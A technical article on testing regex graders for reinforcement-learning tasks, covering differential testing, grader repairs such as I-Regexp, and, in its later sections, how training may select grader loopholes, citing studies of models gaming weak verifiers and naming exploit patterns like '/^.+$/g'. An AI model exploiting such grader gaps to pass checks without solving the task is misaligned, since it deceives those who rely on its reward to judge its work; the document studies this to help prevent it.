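A developer can narrow down a grader's set-up by reading its code and examples, but has to run patterns under both the grader's set-up and the target's to find out how often they disagree. Differential testing does this systematically by running each pattern on the same strings under both set-ups and collecting every disagreement. Unlike a comparison of automata, it needs no reference pattern and handles any syntax that both engines accept.

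### The procedure

For one pattern, the test has six steps:

1. Compile the pattern under the grader's set-up and under the target's. If it compiles under only one, record that and stop.
2. Collect seeds, which are strings that the pattern ought to accept. The task's positive test strings will do, and a generator can add more.
3. Make altered copies of each seed, with one change in each copy.
4. Run the seeds and the copies under both set-ups. Record "match", "no match", "error" and "timeout" as different results.
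5. Save every string on which the results differ. Together with the pattern, it forms a difference witness.
6. Shrink each witness by deleting characters for as long as the two set-ups still disagree.

Shrinking a string on which the grader and target disagree shows which part causes the disagreement. Suppose the grader calls Python's `re.fullmatch`, the target calls `re.search`, and the two disagree about `\d{5}` on `x\n12345`. They still disagree after the x is removed, but both accept if the newline is removed too, so the newline has to stay. The result, `\n12345`, shows that one extra character is enough to make them disagree.

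Hypothesis, a Python library that generates test data, shrinks witnesses automatically. According to its *Strategies Reference*, the text generator shrinks toward shorter strings and toward the character 0, so here it should end at `000000`. That string is easy to read but can hide a second fault, because `12345\n` would shrink to the same six zeros and the developer would never learn about the newline. The name of the alteration is therefore worth saving beside each shrunken witness.

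Deleting one character at a time doesn't always find the shortest string. With the pattern `^(?:ab)*$`, the two Python calls disagree on `abab\n`. Deleting any single character makes them agree, so the shrinking stops there, even though they also disagree on a lone newline. Deleting two adjacent characters at a time finds that shorter string.

For small cases, a developer can skip seeds and try every short string. The exhaustive tester in RE2 (2008) also tries every pattern, up to a chosen length over a small alphabet, to check that three ways of matching agree on where the match lies. A grader's developer already has the pattern, so they only need to list the strings. With the alphabet 0, x and newline, there are 1,093 strings of up to six characters. Python's search and full match disagree on five of them for `\d{5}` and on one, `00000\n`, for `^\d{5}$`. Longer strings or larger alphabets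 soon make this impractical, and the developer then has to rely on chosen alterations to seeds.

### Twelve alterations

Each alteration below aims at a fault from an earlier section. The examples use the seeds `12345`, `ok` and `cafe`.

| Alteration | Example | Fault it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Add a final newline | `12345\n` | permissive dollar |
| Add a carriage return and newline | `12345\r\n` | different line ends, as in Java |
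| Add a newline and text after it | `12345\nx` | multiline mode, or a loose end anchor in Ruby |
| Add text and a newline before it | `x\n12345` | multiline mode, or a loose start anchor in Ruby |
| Add a character at the end | `12345x` | search or prefix match instead of full match |
| Add a character at the start | `x12345` | search instead of prefix or full match |
| Change the case | `OK` | missing or unwanted ignore-case flag |
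| Replace a digit with a non-ASCII one | `1234५` | Unicode meaning of `\d` |
| Replace k with the Kelvin sign | `o\u212a` | different rules for ignoring case |
| Add a Unicode line separator | `12345\u2028` | extra line ends in Java and JavaScript |
| Replace the last character with an emoji | `1234😀` | counting code units instead of code points |
| Add a separate accent | `cafe\u0301` | accents in `\w`, or missing normalization |

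Some faults show up only with particular seeds. Changing case or substituting the Kelvin sign has no effect on a string of digits, and a pattern with several alternatives needs a seed for each. Making only one change to a seed keeps the cause of any disagreement clear, and one change is enough to expose even an unanchored alternative in the middle of a list. For example, appending `x` to the seed `dog` gives `dogx`, which a search for `^cat|dog|bird$` accepts and a full match rejects.

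RE2 (2018) has a separate test for how `^`, `$`, the dot, `\A` and `\z` behave around line endings. Graders need one too, because random strings almost never have the form needed to test this behavior. Unicode has about 1.1 million possible characters, so a uniformly random character added to `12345` is a newline about once in 1.1 million tries. Practical generators favor some characters for this reason. In April 2026, Hypothesis added Unicode line breaks to the strings it tries more often.

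### Why strings made from the pattern miss most faults

Many generators take a pattern and produce strings that match it. If they follow full-match rules, every string they produce for `\d{5}` consists of five digits. A full match and a search with the same engine and flags both accept all of these strings, because F(p) is a subset of S(p). A witness between the two calls must be in S(p) but outside F(p), so these generators never produce one, however many strings they generate.

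By default, Hypothesis's `from_regex` generates strings that contain a match, so it may find inputs that expose a mismatch. For `\A.$` it produces one character, sometimes followed by a newline. Setting `fullmatch=True` removes the newline, so the tests can't reveal that `$` also matches before a trailing newline.

A generator can still reveal that a pattern accepts more than its author thought. In *What does \d match in a regex?*, alexwlchan describes trying `from_regex` on `\d+\(\d+\)` and discovering from the output that Python's `\d` matches non-ASCII digits. But the generator follows only Python's rules. For the quoted-word pattern `^(['"])?[a-z]+\1$`, it should never produce the bare word `name`, which JavaScript accepts but Python rejects.

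The dot causes a similar gap. A test in Debian's *test_regex.py*, a copy of Hypothesis's own test file, requires that the generator never produce a newline for `\A.\Z`. This is correct for Python's default flags, but if the target sets dot-all and the grader doesn't, the generator won't produce the newline that would show the difference.

Altering a valid string is more promising, but the choice of changes matters. *A Search for Improved Performance in Regular Expressions* (2017) describes a method that trims characters from either end of a string and replaces each remaining character with digits and letters. Neither change makes a string longer, so the method cannot produce `123456` or `12345\n` from `12345`. Çakar and colleagues choose strings that cover every edge of the pattern's automaton, but their tests of PCRE still reached only about 40% of the transitions in the engine's code. They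 suspect that automaton coverage is a poor guide for choosing strings. The same would be true for testing a grader, because a textbook automaton has no edge for the trailing newline that `$` permits.

### The five-digit task in numbers

Suppose a grader runs `re.fullmatch` in Python 3.14, and the developer wants to compare it with two possible targets, `re.search` in the same version and JavaScript's `test` without flags. The seeds are the task's two positive strings, 12345 and 00000.

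Each seed gives 13 strings, itself and 12 altered copies, so two seeds and three set-ups give 2 × 13 × 3 = 78 runs for each pattern. Two of the alterations leave digits unchanged, so each seed gives only 11 different strings, and only 66 of the runs are useful. The next table counts the witnesses among the 22 different strings.

| Pattern | Grader against Python search | Grader against JavaScript |
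|---|---|---|
| `\d{5}` | 16 | 18 |
| `^\d{5}$` | 2, with a final newline | 2, with a Devanagari digit |
| `\A[0-9]{5}\z` | 0 | 2, the seeds themselves |

`\d{5}` has a witness for almost every alteration because both targets match regardless of the text around the five digits. The "safe" anchors in the last row need caution because JavaScript without flags treats them as ordinary letters.

A differential test finds only the strings on which two set-ups disagree, so it misses errors they share. For example, Python's search and full match both accept `1234५` for `^\d{5}$`, although the task forbids it. The score therefore also needs labels for whether each string is valid. For this task, a short program can supply them by checking that a string has five characters and that each is an ASCII digit. A developer can't simply label every altered string as negative, because in a task that ignores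 case, changing the case of a valid string leaves it valid.

Adding the 20 altered strings to the five original tests gives 25 tests, two positive and 23 negative. The original grader gave all three patterns full marks. A repaired grader, running these 25 tests under the target's set-up, separates them:

| Pattern | Original grader | Repaired for Python search | Repaired for JavaScript |
|---|---|---|---|
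| `\d{5}` | 5 of 5 | 6 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| `^\d{5}$` | 5 of 5 | 21 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| `\A[0-9]{5}\z` | 5 of 5 | 25 of 25 | 23 of 25 |

The best answer for one target fails on the other, so no single score can be right for both. The reward should also be all-or-nothing. If the grader gave partial credit for each correct result, `^\d{5}$` would still get 84% of the reward on Python, and a pattern that matches nothing would get 92% on either target, since 23 of the 25 strings are negatives.

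One useful check does not require the deployment target. Çakar and colleagues list 16 rewrites that should not change whether a pattern matches, such as replacing `r` with `r|r`, and use them to look for bugs in a single engine. A developer can apply the same rewrite to a grader's input and see whether the results change, apart from any length penalty. For example, a grader that anchors patterns by adding `^` and `$` without a group rejects `12345x` for `[0-9]{5}`, but accepts it for the doubled version because `^[0-9]{5}|[0-9]{5}$` applies each anchor to only one alternative.

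### What a clean run proves

Suppose the developer samples 300 patterns from the policy, tests each one and finds no witness. If a share q of the policy's patterns had a witness, the probability of this result would be (1 − q)³⁰⁰. For q = 1%, that is about 4.9%, so a true rate above 1% would make the result unlikely.

If n patterns show no mismatches, the mismatch rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. This bound comes from solving (1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05 for the mismatch rate q, using the fact that the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 patterns with no mismatches. For 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6/n.

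Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods, stresses that seeing no cases doesn't mean there is no risk and that the rule also applies to subgroups. If only 60 of the 300 patterns came from PHP tasks, the bound for PHP is 3/60, or 5%, compared with 1% for the full set.

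The bound depends on several conditions:

- The patterns must be independent. Thirty answers to each of ten prompts are not 300 independent patterns, because answers to the same prompt tend to share their faults.
- They must come from the same source as the patterns that the developer cares about. A sample from before training gives no bound for the policy afterwards, and a sample of date patterns gives none for email patterns.
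- The bound covers only the mismatches that the chosen strings can reveal. If no test string contains a carriage return, 3,000 clean patterns say nothing about carriage returns.

If one pattern in 10,000 has a certain mismatch, a sample of 300 will miss it 97% of the time. *Normal-Tissue Absence, Rather Than Cross-Patient Prevalence, Limits a Fixed Splice-Junction Panel*, a study of possible cancer markers, notes that in its own field, too, a small sample is expected to show no rare events whether or not they occur. When a rare fault has a known cause, such as a newline setting at the start of a PCRE2 pattern, writing a pattern that includes it by hand is a better test than sampling more.

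### Choosing a repair

If the developer knows the target, the grader should run the pattern on the target's engine, using the same function and flags. This is the only repair that doesn't depend on having a complete list of the differences between the grader and the target. The difficulties are mostly engineering. Starting a new JavaScript process for every string would be slow, so the grader should keep one open and send it all of a pattern's strings together, in a format such as JSON that preserves newlines. Model-written patterns can also take exponential time on a backtracking engine, so each run needs a time limit.

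Matching the target's library version may not be enough. Hazel (2015), in *PCRE2 POSIX newline matching*, reports many failures in PCRE2's standard tests when the library treats a carriage return followed by a newline as the line ending. In one, `(?m)^.*B` on `abc\nB` matches the whole string instead of only the B, because a lone newline no longer ends a line. It is safest to use the same build of the library as the target, for instance by running the grader in the target's container image.

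If the target can't run beside the grader, you can at least test a substitute engine against a log of the target's results. The tests in Go (2010) check Go's regex package against RE2 this way. They read a 59 MB file of patterns, strings and RE2's results, and run each pattern both as a search and wrapped for a full match. They skip one known disagreement, about `\B` in non-ASCII text. But you can't use a log to score a new pattern from a model, because it contains results only for patterns already run.

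One repair is to state the set-up in the prompt, for example "The pattern will run in Python 3.14 with `re.search` and no flags, and must reject a trailing newline." Without that sentence, the prompt leaves open whether `^[0-9]{5}$` or `\A[0-9]{5}\z` is right, and even a perfect grader would penalize some of the model's sensible answers. This repair should be combined with another, because it doesn't change the reward, and a full-match grader still gives `\d{5}` full marks.

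A Python grader can translate a JavaScript pattern so that Python gives the same results as JavaScript. Zac-HD's *js-regex* library does this for several differences. It stops `$` from matching before a trailing newline, limits `\d` and `\w` to ASCII, and raises an error for `\A`, `\Z` and inline flags. It works only with `search`.

The library also shows how hard it is to complete such a list. An early version converted `$` only at the very end of the pattern, so it missed the first `$` in `^abc$|^def$`. According to the 1.0.0 release notes, the library detects all Python-side incompatibilities, but the table on the same page lists Python's named groups as "Not detected (yet)". Backreferences to groups that didn't participate in the match still follow Python's rule, so the quoted-word pattern still gives the wrong result. The project has been unmaintained since August 2020, and JavaScript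 has since added inline flags of the form `(?i:...)`. Translation makes sense only if the target can't run in the grader, and the developer should test the translator against the target.

When a pattern must work in several targets, the grader can run it in each one and reward it only if every result is correct. The grader still needs labels, because a pattern that matches nothing gives the same result in every engine. This repair takes more computing time and rejects patterns that would work well in one target. If the targets are Python's search and JavaScript's `test`, neither `^[0-9]{5}$` nor `\A[0-9]{5}\z` passes. `^[0-9]{5}(?![\s\S])` does, so training would push the policy toward a correct form that few programmers would recognize.

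When RE2's developers compared their engine with PCRE, they had to disregard known differences between the dialects. In a comment in RE2's tester, they list several and complain that PCRE treats the dollar sign as "this weird thing". A grader has to penalize such differences instead.

The last repair is to restrict the syntax by accepting only patterns built from symbols that mean the same thing in every dialect. This removes the model's choice of dialect but makes the patterns less expressive. A standard for such a restricted syntax already exists.

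### I-Regexp

Bormann and Bray (2023) define I-Regexp, which the Internet Engineering Task Force issued as RFC 9485, as a small subset of the regexes in XML Schema (XSD), a language for describing XML documents. They needed it for JSONPath, a query language for JSON, because they could find no regex specification that worked across the popular libraries.

I-Regexp keeps ordinary characters, alternatives, parentheses for grouping, character classes, the dot, counted and uncounted repetition, and Unicode categories such as `\p{Lu}` for capital letters. It leaves out:

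- lookahead, lookbehind, backreferences and captured groups
- `\d`, `\w`, `\s` and `\b`
- lazy and possessive repetition, and counts without a lower bound such as `{,8}`
- flags and non-capturing groups
- anchors, since an I-Regexp must always match the whole string

These omissions remove most of the mismatches described earlier. The result is also always yes or no, so the rule for choosing among several matches doesn't affect it.

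Few engines read I-Regexp directly, so the RFC gives rules for converting patterns. For JavaScript, a program replaces each unescaped dot outside square brackets with `[^\n\r]`, puts `^(?:` before the pattern and `)$` after it, and sets the `u` flag. For PCRE, RE2 and Ruby, the replacement is the same, but the pattern goes between `\A(?:` and `)\z`. The five-digit answer `[0-9]{5}` therefore becomes `^(?:[0-9]{5})$` in JavaScript and `\A(?:[0-9]{5})\z` in PCRE. The deployed program has to use the converted pattern.

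Converting an I-Regexp to JavaScript can change its meaning if a model has added anchors out of habit. I-Regexp's grammar treats `^` and `$` outside square brackets as ordinary characters, so `^[0-9]{5}$` is valid but accepts only strings that include both symbols, such as `^12345$`. The conversion steps don't escape these symbols, so the JavaScript version becomes `^(?:^[0-9]{5}$)$`, which accepts `12345`. A grader that follows the conversion steps and a target that follows the grammar would disagree on every five-digit string. A grader can prevent this by rejecting any `$` or unescaped `^` outside square brackets. To match the characters themselves, a model can write `\^` and `[$]`, which work under both readings.

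The grader also needs a checker to confirm that each pattern follows the grammar. Bormann and Bray recommend checking but allow simple implementations to skip it. Without a checker, `\d` and lookahead pass through the conversion unchanged and reintroduce the differences that the format was meant to remove.

Some converted patterns will not compile in Python or in HTML forms. Python's `re` does not support Unicode categories such as `\p{Lu}` in versions up to 3.15, so a Python program needs another library or a rule against them. HTML forms use JavaScript's `v` flag instead of `u`, and `v` rejects the class `[(]` as a syntax error, although it is valid in I-Regexp and under `u`.

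The RFC Editor's *RFC Errata* lists two reported problems with the I-Regexp RFC's advice on converting older patterns. Bjoern Hoehrmann points out that the suggested replacement for `\S`, `[^ \t\n\r]`, also matches form feeds and vertical tabs, which `\S` excludes in JavaScript and Perl. Joe Hildebrand notes that the suggested pattern for ASCII characters, `[\u0000-\u007f]`, uses `\u` escapes, which I-Regexp doesn't have. Both problems matter most to someone converting a benchmark's reference patterns to I-Regexp.

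### The machine-checked proof

Until recently, the claim that I-Regexp gives the same results everywhere rested on careful reading. *Mechanized semantics for RFC 9485 interoperable regular expressions*, a project at EPFL's Systems and Formalisms Lab, tests the claim for JavaScript with Rocq, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof.

XSD defines the set of strings that each piece of a pattern matches, while JavaScript's standard gives a backtracking procedure. De Santo and colleagues had already written out the JavaScript procedure in Rocq. The EPFL team wrote out XSD's definition and the RFC's conversion to JavaScript in Rocq as well. They then proved that, for every well-formed I-Regexp and every string, the string matches under XSD's definition exactly when the JavaScript procedure finds a match for the converted pattern.

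The anchors caused the main difficulty. A natural proof goes piece by piece, showing that if the result holds for two patterns, it holds for one followed by the other. But the conversion anchors the whole pattern, and a piece such as the `a` in `ab` doesn't reach the end of the string, so it would fail to match if anchored. The team first proved a more general statement about pieces without anchors that allowed more of the pattern to follow, then added the anchors.

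This is much stronger evidence than any number of test strings, since it covers all of them. It still has limits that matter to a grader:

- The proof assumes that multiline mode and ignore-case are off. A target that sets either flag falls outside it.
- It assumes that both sides agree on which characters belong to each Unicode category. Two engines with different versions of Unicode may not.
- It concerns JavaScript's specification. A bug in a browser's engine could still produce a wrong result.
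- It works on syntax trees, in which the program has already parsed the pattern. There a literal dollar remains a literal dollar, so the proof doesn't reveal the problem with unescaped `$` in the RFC's text-based steps.
- It doesn't cover the conversions for PCRE, RE2 and Ruby, which the team mentions as future work.

A developer can rely on the conversion for JavaScript if the grader checks the grammar and handles the two anchor symbols. For PCRE, differential testing is still the best evidence available.

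### When the subset is too small

The obvious objection to I-Regexp is that programmers use lookaround and backreferences for good reasons. How much their absence costs depends on the task.

A lookahead often only shortens a pattern that the subset can also express. To require a lowercase letter, a capital and a digit, a Python programmer might write `(?=.*[a-z])(?=.*[A-Z])(?=.*[0-9]).*`. Without lookahead, the pattern needs an alternative for each order in which the three kinds of character can appear, such as `.*[a-z].*[A-Z].*[0-9].*`. Three conditions need six alternatives, four need 24 and five need 120. A model could write six, but 120 would be hard to maintain. If the target allows several patterns that must all match, splitting the task between them avoids the problem.

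Alternation can replace some backreferences. A pattern for a word in matching quotes becomes `"[a-z]+"|'[a-z]+'`, because there are only two kinds of quote. But no I-Regexp can detect an arbitrary repeated word, as `([a-z]+) \1` does, because the number of possible words has no limit. I-Regexp also can't be used for tasks that extract text, since it only tests whether a string matches.

Bormann and Bray report that one of them surveyed the patterns in recently published RFCs and expected I-Regexp to cover them all, apart from shorthand such as `\d`. That supports using I-Regexp for data formats, but it is weaker evidence about application code, where programmers also use regexes to search and edit text. Restricting patterns to I-Regexp matters less if the target runs Google's RE2, which rejects lookaround and backreferences anyway. A developer who wants to train a model to use those features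 has to run the target's engine instead.

The repairs differ most visibly in which answer to the five-digit task earns full reward:

| Answer | Python search | JavaScript `test` | Both must agree | I-Regexp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `[0-9]{5}` | no | no | no | yes |
| `^\d{5}$` | no | yes | no | no |
| `\A[0-9]{5}\z` | yes | no | no | no |
| `^[0-9]{5}(?![\s\S])` | yes | yes | yes | no |

Each of the four answers is right somewhere, which is why every one of these repairs also needs the sentence in the prompt.

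### What static checks catch

A static check examines a pattern or program without running it. Such checks are fast enough to run on every answer, but they find only the faults that someone has written a rule for.

CodeQL's Ruby rule, which warns about `^` and `$` in validation code, is useful for an application. It looks for a path through the program to the regex, so a grader that has only the model's pattern can't use it.

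CodeQL's similar-looking rule for Python covers a different mistake. *Unmatchable dollar in regular expression* describes a warning about a `$` that can never match, as in `\.\(\w+$\)`, where a closing parenthesis would have to follow the end of the string. The rule does not flag `^\d{5}$`. Its explanation says that the dollar matches only at the end of the input or, in multiline mode, of a line, and omits that it also matches just before a final newline. The example given as the fix, `\.\(\w+\)$`, accepts a file name with a newline after it. A Python project can therefore pass this check and still have the fault that Django fixed in its validators.

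A grader's developer can easily write a better rule because the target is known. For a Python search, the rule could flag every `$` outside square brackets, every `\d`, `\w` and `\b` without the ASCII flag, every inline flag, and every vertical bar outside parentheses in a pattern with anchors. It has to parse the pattern, since a plain text search would also flag the harmless dollar in `[$]`. Because it would still give false alarms, for instance when the target strips newlines before matching, it works better for choosing patterns for differential testing than as a penalty in the reward. It would also miss `[0-9]{5}`, which contains none of the flagged symbols and is wrong only because the target accepts a match anywhere in the string.

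## Judging whether training will select the loophole

Static checks and differential tests cover the patterns a policy writes today. Training changes the policy, so a fault in 2% of its patterns may spread to nearly all of them or stay at 2%. The outcome depends mainly on whether faulty patterns earn more reward than sound ones.

A loophole is neutral if faulty and sound patterns earn the same average reward. Training then favors neither, and the model keeps its earlier tendencies, such as writing `$` for the end of the string. Training selects the loophole if faulty patterns earn more, usually because they pass the tests more easily.

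### How fast a selected fault spreads

Let p now stand for the share of the policy's attempts that contain the fault, instead of for a pattern. Let rF be the average reward of the faulty attempts and rS that of the sound ones, so the average over all attempts is p·rF + (1 − p)·rS. In a simple model of training, the faulty share grows in proportion to how far rF lies above that average:

dp/dt = p(1 − p)(rF − rS)

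Game theorists call this the replicator equation. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) presents it as the limit of a learning update as its step size shrinks to zero. *Wasserstein Flow Meets Replicator Dynamics* (2021) finds the same form in an idealized version of PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm.

Suppose the task is to recognize valid dates, and the grader has the JavaScript fault described earlier, where a reused regex object with the `g` flag keeps its position between tests. If positive and negative test strings alternate, `/^.+$/g` always passes, so rF = 1.0. A real date pattern is hard to write, and the policy's genuine attempts pass 60% of the time, so rS = 0.6.

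Under the equation, the odds p/(1 − p) grow exponentially at the rate rF − rS. If p starts at 0.02 and rF − rS = 0.4, the odds start at 0.02/0.98 = 1/49. They reach 1 when e^(0.4t) = 49, so t = ln 49 / 0.4 ≈ 9.7.

| Time t | Faulty share, rewards 1.0 and 0.6 | Faulty share, equal rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% |
| 5 | 13% | 2% |
| 9.7 | 50% | 2% |
| 15 | 89% | 2% |
| 20 | 98% | 2% |

The unit of time depends on the learning rate, so 9.7 is not a number of training steps. The equation also rests on assumptions that real training breaks:

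- The rewards stay constant. In practice the policy gets better at writing sound patterns, so rS rises. If the gap closes evenly from 0.4 to zero over ten units of time, the faulty share stops at about 13%.
- The policy produces many samples. With eight answers per prompt and a 2% fault, about 85% of the groups contain no faulty answer for the reward to reinforce.
- The fault already occurs. A share of zero stays at zero, although a real policy may stumble on a new pattern.
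- Each prompt has its own dynamics. A language model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so training on one task changes its answers to others.

The algorithm matters too. GRPO, a widely used method, samples a group of answers to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives a version of the equation for GRPO in which the factor p(1 − p) is squared, so a rare fault spreads more slowly at first. With a fixed advantage, going from 2% to 10% takes 77% of the time needed to go from 2% to 50%, compared with 44% in the simple equation.

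GRPO's division by the standard deviation can also magnify a small bonus. Suppose eight answers all pass, and a length penalty gives seven anchored patterns 0.90 and one unanchored pattern 0.95. After the division, the unanchored pattern has an advantage of about 2.65, the same as if only it had passed. A variant called Dr. GRPO omits the division, according to Gupta and Joshi, so the bonus stays small.

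### Where the five-digit faults fall

The table assumes that the grader for the five-digit task calls `re.fullmatch` in Python 3.14 with the original five test strings, and that the target calls `re.search`. It compares each faulty pattern with a sound alternative, first when every passing pattern earns 1 and then with a length penalty.

| Fault | Sound alternative | Pass-or-fail reward | With a length penalty |
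|---|---|---|---|
| `$`, which allows a final newline | `\z` | neutral | selected |
| `\d`, which allows other scripts' digits | `[0-9]` | neutral | selected |
| No anchors | `\A` and `\z` | neutral | selected |
| `(?m)` before `^` and `$` | `\A` and `\z`, no flag | neutral | selected against |

The `(?m)` row compares two complete patterns on the assumption that they differ only in these symbols. The sound pattern, `\A[0-9]{5}\z`, has 12 characters and `(?m)^[0-9]{5}$` has 14, so the length penalty favors the sound one.

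Which faults training selects depends on the grader. If the grader searches, `\d{5}` wrongly matches 123456, so training works against missing anchors. If it runs Python 3.13, `\z` doesn't compile, so attempts that use it get no reward and `$` becomes more common even without a length penalty. A grader that searches also favors `$` over `\z` if it leaves a newline at the end of each positive string, as described earlier.

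A neutral loophole can still do harm. Suppose 90% of a policy's attempts have the fault of ending in `$`, and training raises the pass rate from 40% to 95% for attempts with and without the fault. The share of attempts with the fault stays at 90%, but the share that have it and pass rises from 36% to about 86%.

### When equal rewards still shift the habit

The faulty share can change even when the grader rewards faulty and correct patterns equally. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, point out that under an ordinary policy gradient, the more common of two equally rewarded answers becomes more common relative to the other as long as some answers still fail. If a policy writes `$` more often than `\z`, this effect favors `$`.

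Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, give a general condition. They divide answers into correct ones, accepted errors and rejected ones, and calculate how the ratio of accepted errors to correct answers changes during training. Two effects determine the direction:

- Accepted errors contribute to the update in proportion to their share of the accepted answers, so a larger share strengthens its own growth.
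- A change that makes correct answers more likely than rejected ones may also favor accepted errors over correct answers, or do the reverse.

In a regex task, a model that learns the right repetition count could also become more likely to write a whole familiar pattern such as `^\d{5}$`, including the `$`. This depends on the model's parameters, so a developer can't predict it from the reward function alone.

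### A weak test suite with little effect

The best evidence on neutral loopholes comes from *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026). Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to write short Python programs. Five runs earned reward by passing the tests that came with MBPP, a public set of programming tasks with about three tests per task. Another five had to pass about 105 extra tests per task instead. All ten runs lasted 400 steps and used the same tasks and settings.

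The weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 percentage points. But the models trained on the weak tests finished only 0.20 points behind on held-out tasks scored by the extra tests. The share of rewarded answers that were wrong stayed about the same from the first steps onward, and the model already produced the same wrong outputs before training.

This is close to the regex case, where a model writes `$` out of habit and the tests happen not to catch it. But each weak MBPP test suite accepted a different set of wrong programs, while a grader that calls `re.fullmatch` lets missing anchors pass in every task. Zhang also limits the finding to small models and 400 steps.

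### Graders that rewarded an easier answer

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse et al., 2026) studies a task much like writing a regex from examples. The model sees descriptions of trains, each labeled eastbound or westbound, and must state a rule such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". A weak verifier checks only whether the rule labels these trains correctly, so a model can pass by listing the eastbound trains by name. The researchers exposed such answers by renaming the trains, since a real rule still works after the change but a list of the old names doesn't.

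On 1,000 tasks, GPT-5 Nano gave 368 answers that passed the weak check but failed after renaming, while GPT-5 gave four. The models that the researchers classed as trained without verifiable rewards gave none. These models differ in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the cause. The researchers also trained two copies of a seven-billion-parameter model that differed only in the verifier. With the weak verifier, the two scores separated at around step 250, and by step 500 they were about 3.5 points apart out of a maximum of 10. With the renaming check, the gap stayed near zero.

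The regex equivalent of a list of trains is `^(12345|00000)$`, which copies the positive strings. The study therefore applies well to cases where test strings are missing. It is weaker evidence about omitted anchors, because adding `^` and `$` is much easier than finding a hidden rule, so leaving them out gives a policy less advantage.

Moya and colleagues produced a more extreme result with a 500-million-parameter model. The model had to replace digits in a sequence according to given rules, but the verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint with a wrong beginning and the right ending, so copying it always passed. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the answers on test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct.

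A verifier that reads only the last two digits resembles a full-match grader that gives the same score with or without anchors. However, the researchers planted the hint in every prompt, and they had first trained the model on a mixture in which 30% of the examples were errors that the verifier accepts. The experiment shows what can happen when an error is both common and easier than the real task, but not how a policy would find a rare regex fault without help.

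*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) tests a fault closer to the choice of match call. One of its math verifiers accepts the right number anywhere in a response, much as a search accepts a match anywhere in a string. It wrongly accepted 100 of 120 incorrect responses. Requiring a marked final answer reduced this to 28. When a simple search program kept and altered the highest-scoring response templates, the average reward reached 0.967, while the stricter check accepted only 15.4% of responses. The program chose among ready-made templates, so how quickly it found exploits is weak evidence of how quickly a language model would find them when it has to write its own answers.

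### Which errors change what the policy learns

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied what makes an accepted error harmful. They trained models on arithmetic with a verifier that also accepted any response containing a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", accuracy improved but stopped short of its normal level. When it was "python", accuracy collapsed because the model began to write code with invented output instead of calculating.

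Two properties of the trigger explained most of the difference: how often it appeared before training, and whether responses containing it tended to be better or worse than average. In bad responses, common triggers caused collapse, while rare ones usually faded away.

For regexes, this suggests that `$` and `/^.+$/g` carry different risks. A model that adds `$` usually does so in an otherwise sensible pattern, so rewarding it should leave the rest of the skill intact. `/^.+$/g` contains nothing about the task, and a policy that adopts it stops learning about dates. That pattern is also rare at the start of training, so it may never spread.

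In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter model to explain why an access-control program allowed or blocked an action. They could measure true reward exactly because a second program could calculate which facts determined each decision. They trained the model for 150 steps against several faulty verifiers and also scored every answer with the exact verifier.

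A verifier that checked only whether the cited facts were enough to determine the decision rewarded padding, since adding irrelevant facts never lowers the score. By the end of training, it gave answers to held-out cases an average score of 0.940, while their true score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. Training against the exact verifier raised the true score to 0.838 in one run and 0.905 in another. The harm recurred in all ten runs on a second implementation but was much smaller, and the researchers could not explain why.

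Before training, researchers measured each verifier's selection error, which is the probability that it prefers the worse of two answers, with a tie counting as half. Verifiers that gave wrong scores but ranked answers nearly correctly did little damage. For example, if one of a regex grader's negative strings is so garbled that every pattern rejects it, all the scores rise equally and the ranking doesn't change.

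The same measurement works for three answers to the five-digit task. Under a Python search, the 25-string test from the previous section ranks `\A[0-9]{5}\z` first, `^\d{5}$` second and `\d{5}` third. The original grader gives all three full marks, so every comparison is a tie and its selection error is 0.5. With a length penalty, it ranks the worse pattern higher in every pair, so its selection error is 1. Three patterns are too few for an estimate, but a developer can repeat the calculation on a few hundred from the untrained policy.

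### Faults that every task accepts

One grader usually scores many tasks, so a mismatch in its set-up affects all of them. Li and colleagues tested whether this matters by training a tiny model on 64 multiplication problems. For each problem, their verifier accepted the right product and one wrong answer. They varied only how many problems shared the same wrong answer, so the verifier's error rate never changed.

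Before training, wrong answers that the verifier accepted made up 12.8% of the rewarded answers. Training reduced that share to 2.5% when each problem accepted a different wrong answer. When all the problems accepted the same one, the share ended at 16.0% on average, but the ten runs varied so widely that this rise could be chance. At the next higher learning rate, the shared error grew sharply in all ten runs. Giving each problem its own copy of the model removed the effect of sharing the error, which suggests that the shared parameters caused it.

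Accepting a wrong answer on one problem makes that answer more likely on all of them, and rejecting it has the opposite effect. A regex grader that never tests a trailing newline accepts `$` in every task, so no task discourages it. If only one task's tests have a gap, such as a missing string with extra text at both ends, the other tasks still reject the mistake. This suggests that a set-up mismatch is more likely to spread than a gap in a single test suite.

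The right products varied from problem to problem, so only the wrong answer gained from repetition. Regex tasks differ because sound habits such as `[0-9]` and `\z` also recur, and each task that rewards them strengthens them in other tasks. The effect may therefore help whichever habit is already more common.

Training often includes a KL penalty as a safeguard, which discourages the policy from moving far from the original model. Li and colleagues found that a strong penalty preserved the original mix of right and wrong answers. Such a penalty would hold back a new exploit, but it would also preserve a model's existing habit of using `$`.

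### No documented case with regexes

No published case seems to show a model learning during training to exploit an anchor, flag or dialect mismatch. The prediction that a model could learn this is an inference from the studies above, which used other tasks and mostly small models.

EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that, across many variations of reinforcement learning on coding tasks, models learned to exploit the grader very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. Models don't need to discover most regex mismatches, because they already write `$` and `\d`. For those mismatches, training is more likely to preserve a bad habit than to teach a new exploit, and a length penalty could make the habit worse. Tricks that look deliberate, such as `/^.+$/g`, are possible, but there is less evidence for them.

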